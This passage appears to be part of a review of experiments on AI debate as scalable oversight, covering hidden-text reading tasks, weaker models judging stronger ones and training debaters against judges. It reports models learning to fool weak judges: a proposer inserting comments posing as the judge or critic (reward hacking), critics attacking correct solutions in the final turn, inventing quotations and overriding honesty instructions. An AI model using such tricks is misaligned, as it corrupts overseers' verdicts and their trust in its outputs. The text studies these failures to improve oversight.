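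Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average, but their judges still did worse. The amount of text therefore can't explain the whole advantage of debate, and it also matters who chooses the text. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can quote at length but leave out the one scene that would show the answer is wrong. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges' failure to get the key evidence from such a consultant contributed to 52% of the mistakes in consultancies.

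When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 had the same access to the story as the students it replaced, so the information gap was as wide as before. But it made poorer use of the text, quoting only about a third as much new text per round in debates and often repeating itself. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

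Michael and colleagues gave several explanations for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a liar risked exposure. Their judges could ask questions. And since the judges could not skim the story, they had to pay attention to the debaters. These explanations are plausible, but the new experiment changed all of these things at once. It also used a different baseline. The earlier experiments compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone, whereas Michael and colleagues compared two experts with one. They didn't test whether judges would have done just as well with only the quotations from both sides.

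### What a verified quotation can settle

One of the transcripts Michael and colleagues picked out as instructive concerns "The Cool War", a story about the Russian spy Pashkov and his American rival, Colonel James. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. One debater had to argue for the correct answer, that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the other had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

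The first debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of weapons, claimed "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The second quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge's confidence in the second debater's answer, which was wrong, rose from 50% to 70%.

In the next round, the first debater showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and the judge swung to 60% for the right answer. The decisive quotation, which came next, showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it on the front seat of a stolen car, where the authorities would find it. The second debater, whom the judge had pressed for more of the sale scene, then supplied the lines in which Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge finished at 99% for the right answer, explaining that the first debater's evidence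 came later in the story and that the second had not disputed it.

The quotations established that Pashkov made the remark about disturbances, that he stole the invoice and that he planted it. Without certified text, the debaters could have argued over whether each of these facts was made up. The software also showed each quotation's position in the story, so the judge could see that the sale came before the arrest.

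But none of the quotations gives Pashkov's reason for selling the weapons. Both debaters quoted accurately, and each could have accepted every line the other quoted. They disagreed about whether Pashkov meant what he told his customers. The judge had to work that out from what Pashkov did next and from a general idea of how spies behave. Another possibility, which no quotation rules out, is that he wanted both things.

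The inference was easy enough that, once the judge had seen the relevant lines, they could interpret them nearly as well as the debaters could. The experiment withholds facts from people who are able to reason about them. In another session on the same question, a judge heard only from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge answered incorrectly. An opponent would have had a strong reason to bring up the invoice.

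Checked quotations help less when the judge can't follow the inference. In the warfarin case, a debater might quote a study showing that ibuprofen barely changes the standard clotting test. The layperson can be certain that the quotation is accurate and still not know whether the finding means the combination is safe. An opponent may find another source that explains the danger in plain words. But if no such source exists, because the point follows only from several technical results taken together, more quotations won't make the reasoning easier for the layperson to judge. Similarly, checking a quotation of every line in a mathematical proof confirms that the lines are there, but not that each follows from the one before.

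Even the QuALITY stories contain some of this difficulty. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them and required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%.

### Language models on both sides

Khan and colleagues again hid the story from the judges, but replaced the human debaters with language models. They used both people and models as judges, and described the judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable". GPT-4-Turbo, for example, could debate with access to the story and judge without it.

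The debates ran for three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words. Debaters tagged their quotations, and a simple program checked whether each one exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The transcript labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges had instructions to trust only the verified ones. The model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway.

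| Judge accuracy with the story hidden | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

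Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%, but the size of the improvement is approximate because the two figures come from different questions. Judges would remember a story they had already judged, so the researchers measured unaided accuracy on 24 questions and used a separate 47 for the main test.

It is unclear why model debaters helped here when they had failed to in the earlier experiment. Stronger models explain the difference only in part, at most. Khan and colleagues ran several preliminary rounds with human judges, the first using GPT-4-32k, the same model Michael and colleagues had used. In every round, including that one, judges were right in between 86% and 92% of debates and did better than with consultancy. The prompts, questions and judges also differed from the earlier study, and any of these could be responsible. Letting judges ask questions apparently doesn't explain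 the difference, since human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript.

The researchers also asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each speech, and a second model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. To compare the resulting debaters, they held a tournament and calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

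1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The version of GPT-4-Turbo that chose from 16 speeches was rated 141, so it should beat a debater rated 0 about 69% of the time. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. The ratings depend only on whom the judge believed, so they don't require an answer key.

More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. Persuasion helped both sides, but it helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate judgements, because consultants with the wrong answer gained the most. A likely reason for the difference is that the story contains better evidence for the right answer, and a skilled debater on that side will find it and show it to the judge alongside the opponent's case. A consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent to present that evidence.

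This still leaves open how much the arguing itself contributes. Khan and colleagues ran versions in which the debaters could only quote, or could only argue. With arguments alone, GPT-4-Turbo did worse as a judge, as expected, since debaters could make up the plot. But it did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments gave the wrong side a chance to explain away the evidence. The researchers kept the combined format because it is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. Model judges also did best after only one or two rounds. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said that quotations mostly decided their answer.

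These findings fit the results of Parrish and colleagues better than the opposite headlines suggest. In both, judges benefited from the text the two sides selected, while the surrounding argument helped them little or made things worse. Debate looks much better in the later experiments partly because the judge has no other way to see the text.

### Why they chose a hidden text

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues explained how they arrived at this design. They compared information asymmetry, which can exist even when all parties are the same model, with two other regimes. In the capability-asymmetric regime, the debaters are stronger models than the judge. In the symmetric regime, the debaters have neither more information nor more capability than the judge.

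Debate hadn't worked in the other two regimes. In the symmetric regime, the researchers had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU. Simpler prompting methods did better on all of them except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers also tried harder science questions from GPQA, which GPT-4 usually got wrong by itself, but the debaters didn't know enough to make a good case. In the capability-asymmetric regime, Claude 2, a weaker model, judged debates between GPT-4 debaters, and the debates did not improve its answers on tasks such as MMLU. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments.

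A hidden text avoids several of these problems. The judge can't ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. The experimenters can use the best available model as the judge, because the gap doesn't depend on the judge being weak. A long story also usually contains something that a debater can quote in favour of a wrong answer. On mathematical or factual questions, models often refused to argue for a falsehood or pointed out the error in their own case, because they had been trained to be honest. If the debater assigned the wrong answer always gives up, the judge gets a perfect score and the experiment doesn't test whether debate can expose a determined liar.

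These are sensible reasons for choosing a test bed, but they also mean that the encouraging numbers come from the only one of the three kinds of gap where debate had helped. The 76% and 88% show that debate can pass information from one party to an equally capable party that lacks it. The failures with Claude 2 and GPQA involved the other kinds of gap, though these were side experiments with 2023 models. Kenton and colleagues later studied those gaps more thoroughly.

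### Stories the judge may remember

Hiding a story from a language model achieves little if the model was trained on it. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on the QuALITY stories from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are free to download. This did not affect their results, because GPT-4 was only a debater, and debaters were given the story. But a model judge could answer from memory while appearing to follow the debate.

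The "naive judge" baseline in Khan and colleagues' paper checks whether judges remember the story. Naive judges answer without a transcript, so those who remember the story should do better than chance. The models scored 48%, about what guessing would produce, and the human judges scored 60%. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s and few of the judges are likely to have read them, so the extra ten points presumably came from noticing which option sounded more like a correct answer. A score above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a judge remembers the story, but it does narrow the capability gap, whether or not it comes from memory.

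The check can also miss knowledge of the story, because a naive judge sees only the question, while the judge of a debate sees character names, a plot summary and several sentences quoted from the text. A model that cannot answer a question about Pashkov and the Cubans might still recognise "The Cool War" after reading a few lines of it. Experimenters could test for this by giving the judge a quotation and asking it to continue the story.

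A clean result also applies only to the models tested, so each new judge needs its own unaided score. QuALITY has been public since 2021, along with the answers to most of its questions, and a newer model may have trained on the questions as well as the stories.

Human judges can also get information in less obvious ways. A debate about one question reveals part of the plot, which would help the judge answer another question about the same story, so both teams let each person judge only one question per story. Debaters arguing for the wrong answer also tend to take longer to write their speeches, so Michael and colleagues hid the difference by showing the judge each pair of speeches only when both were ready.

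### Training debaters to win

The experiments so far used models that had not been trained to debate, and relied on prompts and a choice among several drafts to make them more convincing. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, in which a model learns from winning and losing. Ansh Radhakrishnan tried this on QuALITY at Anthropic (2023), using reinforcement learning to train debaters in single-turn debates judged by models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that Radhakrishnan's training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

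Arnesen and colleagues had more success with a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate transcripts from the two earlier studies, and then had it debate copies of itself. Whenever it was the trained side's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The debate split in two and continued to the end along both branches, and each speech received as its reward r the average confidence that the judge ended up having in that side. The usual version of the training method, direct preference optimisation, only uses the information about which of two outputs was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was, so they trained the model to prefer speech y₀ over y₁ with probability

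P = σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target is about 80%. For two equally effective speeches it is 50%, and the model learns nothing about which to prefer. The answer key plays no part in this reward.

After training, the model won 82.5% of debates against its earlier version, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions was 4 percentage points higher. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

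The more revealing part of the study is a set of baselines that remove the elements of debate one at a time.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
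| Debate | Both sides' speeches, written in reply to each other | 77% |

Debate is nine points better than ordinary consultancy, and seven of those points appear before the debaters have replied to each other. The researchers also found that single-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, led to judgements just as accurate as two-turn debates. The original case for debate relied on refutation, but refutation hardly seems to matter in this experiment, either because the models aren't good at it or because the judge doesn't benefit from it.

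The first explanation seems likely to be at least partly right. In the sample transcript that Arnesen and colleagues printed, both debaters start their second speech by complaining that the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation". Skilled people may do better. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge gave weight to one side's failure to answer the other's evidence.

Two further details affect what the 4-point improvement means. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, so the judge saw more of the text it was missing. They may have learned that evidence wins debates, which is good, but the extra quotation also narrowed the gap that the experiment was meant to maintain. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, was also a much more capable model than the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage was access to the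 story.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) kept the hidden text but changed the prompts instead of the model. The researchers wrote 35 prompts describing debating strategies, five for each of seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. They ran the prompts against each other in tournaments for 20 generations. After each generation, they discarded the lower-rated half within each style and had a language model write variations on the rest. As a control, they kept the worst prompts in one style, called "inept".

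Reedi and colleagues ran this process with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt rose in the ratings by winning debates, whether or not its answer was right. Under the truth goal, two prompts formed a team and both gained if the judge found the right answer, so this goal requires an answer key. They then compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The drop was up to 13.94% smaller for strategies selected for persuasion, and their accuracy on new questions was as good or better. Strategies selected for helping the judge reach a known answer may fit the selection questions too closely, especially since some runs used as few as three questions.

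Higher-rated strategies also tended to produce more accurate judgements, as in the work of Khan and colleagues. The correlation was 0.89 in a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, but that run used only ten questions. If the plot included prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, those would also make the correlation look stronger. In a run with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but a style called "deception" overtook them in the last two. Deceptive strategies can win without lowering the judge's accuracy, because each argues for the right answer as often as for the wrong one, and the story still contains better quotations for the right one. That protection comes from the text and the quotation rules, so it would be weaker on questions where nothing comparable can be quoted.

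## Weaker models judging stronger ones

Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters only one advantage. Kenton and colleagues expected superhuman systems to differ from people in many other ways, including reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so in 2024 they created a gap by using models of different ability. A strong language model debates, and a smaller or older model takes the place of the human judge. Both see the whole question, but the judge is worse at working out the answer.

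Using a model as the judge makes these experiments much cheaper. Researchers can widen or narrow the gap by switching judges, and they can give the same judge one question in several formats because it doesn't remember earlier attempts. The 2024 study used about 5 million model calls, far more than anyone could have collected from people. But the design assumes that a weak model misjudges arguments in roughly the way a person would.

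### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant. The four judges were Google's small open model Gemma 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers.

Three tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing: MMLU, TruthfulQA, the ordinary GPQA questions, a set of school mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles. In the logic puzzles, the judge had to choose between two chains of reasoning that started from statements such as "Fae is a cat". The experimenters made the wrong chain by swapping "is" and "is not". The ninth task had college questions with images, which only Gemini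 1.5 Pro could judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate led to better judgements than consultancy on both kinds of task, but it did not always beat having the judge answer directly. When the experimenters hid the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, much as it had in Khan and colleagues' experiments. But all four judges did better when they could read the text themselves than they did with debate. On tasks with no hidden text, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate.

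On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues thought they could learn little about oversight from two of the four judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make much use of the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so there was no gap for debate to close. From the other two, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, they concluded that debate has a small benefit or none.

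This requirement is sensible, but without a way to tell beforehand whether a judge is too weak or too strong, one can use it to explain away almost any failure of debate. The evidence from the two judges in the middle is also weak. They were about equally good at judging, so the difference between p = 0.037 and p = 0.1 probably doesn't mean much. One result just under 0.05 among several comparisons could easily be luck.

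The transcripts suggest that the judges often failed to use help they received. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11, the judge made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning. They also examined 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA, which had more varied causes. Six came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

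Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges then relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also pointed out that developers mostly train and test language models on answering questions, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. If so, some of these failures reflect a lack of practice at judging, and training judges on debates could reduce them without making the judges better at the underlying questions.

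### Letting the stronger model choose its answer

A system in ordinary use would give the answer it considers best, not one researchers picked for it. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed testing this with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly and its opponent must defend the other.

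The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the existing transcripts in which it had defended the same answer, so they didn't need to run new conversations. It correctly answered 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of judges in this setting. Suppose the stronger model, acting as a consultant, is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge that always agrees with it scores 84% but never catches a mistake. A judge that catches 8 of the 16 mistakes and wrongly rejects 8 correct answers also scores 84%, but half of its rejections are correct, so its verdicts would give the stronger model some information about its mistakes.

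In open consultancy, the judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training on those verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In open debate, judges were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers.

Judges were also worse at catching wrong answers the consultant had chosen than ones the researchers had assigned to it. Kenton and colleagues attributed this to question difficulty. A model usually chooses a wrong answer because the question is hard, whereas researchers assign wrong answers to easy questions too. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overestimate how often a judge would catch a model's own mistakes.

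### Other ways to weaken a judge

Experimenters can also create a gap by restricting a capable judge, for example by withholding tools. Carro and colleagues mention *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), by Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, as an example of a study where the gap is access to tools. If only the debaters can run code, they can find out what a program prints, while the judge has to trace it line by line. Experimenters can also stop the judge from reasoning step by step before it answers.

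Handicapping a capable model lets researchers change one of the judge's abilities and leave the rest alone, which they can't do by replacing one model with another. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B differ in size, training data and developer, so it is hard to say what made one a better judge. But a handicapped judge still has all the knowledge of the capable model, and may recognise a sound argument that a smaller model would not. Carro and colleagues preferred judges that did worse than the debater on standard benchmarks, because the gap then covers a broader range of abilities.

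### Comparing the critic with the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict when debate will help. In their experiments, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend an answer it would otherwise call wrong. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, reads the problem and everything the two wrote, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

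They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Because most solutions were correct, a judge who accepted everything could score well on plain accuracy. They therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, precision P is the share of accepted solutions that really are correct, and recall R is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. These combine into

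F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for rejecting wrong solutions. The table below gives the scores from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post about the same experiments, along with the share of problems each model solved by itself.

| Task and models (proposer and critic / judge) | Solved alone | Judge sees solution only | Solution and defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
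|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

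Debate was significantly better than consultancy for three of the five pairs. The gap in solve rates between the two models does not explain which three. Gemini 3 Flash's solve rate on puzzles was 50 points below the stronger model's, and it benefited a great deal from debate. Qwen3-4B trailed by 13 points on programming problems and did not benefit, while Qwen3.5-35B trailed by less than 9 points and did.

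The critic's and judge's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones did predict the results. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at this than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good. This makes sense, because a critic that can't recognise mistakes more reliably than the judge can give it little useful information. Solving ability is therefore the wrong measure of the gap in this kind of experiment, since a judge may be unable to write a program but still able to see that someone else's program fails on a given input.

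Elasky and colleagues proposed a second condition, that the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They reviewed the transcripts behind correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done its own checking. The judges in the three successful pairs did so at least 78% of the time. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% to 82% of cases when there was no critic, but only in 16% to 31% when there was one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary.

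A single critique gave the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which fits what Arnesen and colleagues found with hidden stories. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges in the successful pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them. The size of the gain depends on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the improvement for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7.

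The later post added three pairs on mathematics problems, and Elasky and colleagues counted two of them as successes. For one of these, the gpt-oss pair, the judge's score rose from 0.682 in consultancy to 0.746 in debate, but it was 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic only offset that effect.

Elasky and colleagues also found that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is to be expected, since the critic is more likely to be wrong about hard problems. Still, they concluded that the judges were probably often accepting the critic's conclusion without checking it. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that the successful judges did their own checking. Perhaps a judge can work through a solution and still be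 swayed by the critic's conclusion.

If the judge mostly follows the critic, the result depends on the critic being honest, and these experiments did not reward the critic for lying. One reader who had worked on earlier debate studies objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial, and planned to test how well it works when the models train on the judge's verdicts.

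### Training against a weak judge

Training gives the stronger model an incentive to find the judge's weaknesses. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it.

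The proposer became more accurate on new problems. It did better than a model trained without a critic but worse than one trained directly on the answer key. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

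The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Even if the judge rejects most of them, a correct solution may still be slightly more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, which gives the proposer something to learn from. A protocol can therefore produce a better model and a less reliable judge at the same time, so an experiment that measures only one of these gives incomplete results.

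Wells and colleagues repeated the experiment with the debaters' own model as the judge. This judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and training with or without a critic then led to similar results. The judge was too strong for the comparison to be informative. All these results come from a single training run per protocol, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

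Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training with less compute by having the proposer write up to 20 solutions and selecting those the judge liked. Without a critic, choosing from more solutions made the judge more likely to accept the selected ones, but also made them less accurate. Adding one critique removed this effect. The experiment used only ten programming questions, and selecting the critic's text as well brought small further gains that were not statistically significant.

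*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is a variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the judgments. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in how it is calculated. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the answer key to measure the results but not to train the debaters.

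The proposer and critic, called Alice and Bob, were again the same model. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, Alice received the same kind of reward, but there was no critic.

The capability gap in this experiment emerged during training. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. Alice started slightly below that level and peaked at 74.7% in debate, about eight points above the judge. That gap is modest compared with the one people would face with a superhuman system, but it was enough for Alice to start misleading the judge.

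To track whether she did, the researchers needed a measure that a careless judge could not score well on. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 72 of those along with 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 73% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because it accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, 96%.

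Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. She had learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy remained close to its peak of 74.7%, compared with peaks of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The two-point improvement is small. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, which is too confident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse, because on a task without an answer key, nobody would know when a model had reached its peak and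 training should stop.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. In some runs they had instructed Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but training overrode these instructions and it behaved as it did without them. The 2026 studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that a critic rewarded for winning learns to fool a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues also found that a word limit kept this under control.

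They also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice then misled the judge sooner. Bob's critiques turned into bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him greatly improved her accuracy with the weakened judge, nearly to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no replies. Replies made no difference in the work by Elasky and colleagues, possibly because their critic had not learned to make things up, so the proposer had less to correct.

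In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned well when rewarded for deciding correctly whether Alice was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that a critic can be more accurate than the judge and still have trouble convincing it, either because the judge rarely changes its verdict or because its verdicts are too erratic to learn from.

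### People and models judging the same debates

None of these training experiments shows how people would have judged the same arguments. Carro and colleagues compared people and models directly by having both judge the same debates. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with ten pairs of specific claims for each. One topic was supersonic aircraft, and someone who believes they never existed is likely to accept the false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, and to reject the true claim that it restricted an existing market.

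| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The people became more accurate after reading a debate. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Part of the debate group's improvement may be chance, because the group started below the 50% that guessing would give, and guesses tend to drift back towards 50% when people answer again. But another group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading debates, before its members discussed them together. That gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but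 it suggests that the effect isn't just a return to chance.

Most of the models answered more than 84% of the questions correctly before reading a debate, probably because their training data covered these topics. They were weaker than the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on general benchmarks. Even after reading a debate, people were far less accurate than most of the models had been before it. A model that starts at 85% is a poor stand-in for a person who starts at 41%, even if it is much weaker than the debater on other tests.

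Carro and colleagues tentatively read their results as further evidence that judges benefit only within an intermediate range of strength. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close in ability to the debater to benefit, and the small open models too weak. The result for Gemma 3 4B resembles that of Gemma 7B two years earlier. But the explanation doesn't work well for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which began with almost the same accuracy on these questions before Claude Sonnet 4 got worse and GPT-5.2 got better. People don't fit a single scale of ability either, since they presumably had the largest gap of all and still benefited.

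To make the models start from ignorance, the researchers also instructed them to hold a general belief about each topic. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the other half, which lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. When it held a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

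Claude was following instructions to take on a perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. When it stuck to the false belief, it might have found the arguments unconvincing or might just have been playing its role, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A person who holds a false belief may also be stubborn, but they actually believe it. The size of the effect also varied a great deal between models.

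When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. The same method did not significantly help panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Discussion did help panels of seven that combined several models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those panels also had varied personas, so the mixture of models may not have been the cause.

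Some errors in the other experiments also look specific to models. The 2024 study found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because the judges preferred text from their own model family. Alice's trick of writing comments in the judge's voice would probably work less well on a person, who knows what they have and haven't decided. Human judges have their own weaknesses, such as getting tired and stopping too early, as some did in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

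Human and model judges are most alike when the experiment hides a text from the judge. Debate helped people and models equally in the work by Khan and colleagues, where neither group knew the story. When the judge's own knowledge and beliefs matter, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, a model's result is not a good guide to how a person would do. That is unfortunate, because researchers hoped to study gaps in knowledge and reasoning by using weaker models as judges.

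Model judges remain useful for studying how a protocol behaves in training, which requires far more verdicts than people could give. They may also be used as overseers in practice. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues described using the previous generation of models to judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed. If a developer does this, an experiment with a weaker model as judge is a small-scale version of its actual oversight process, though people would still need a way to decide whether to trust the first judge in the series.

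## How much of the gap a protocol closes

A judge who reaches 75% accuracy has gained a lot if the unaided score was 48%, and much less if it was 70%. For this reason, researchers sometimes report the gap recovered as well as the accuracy:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

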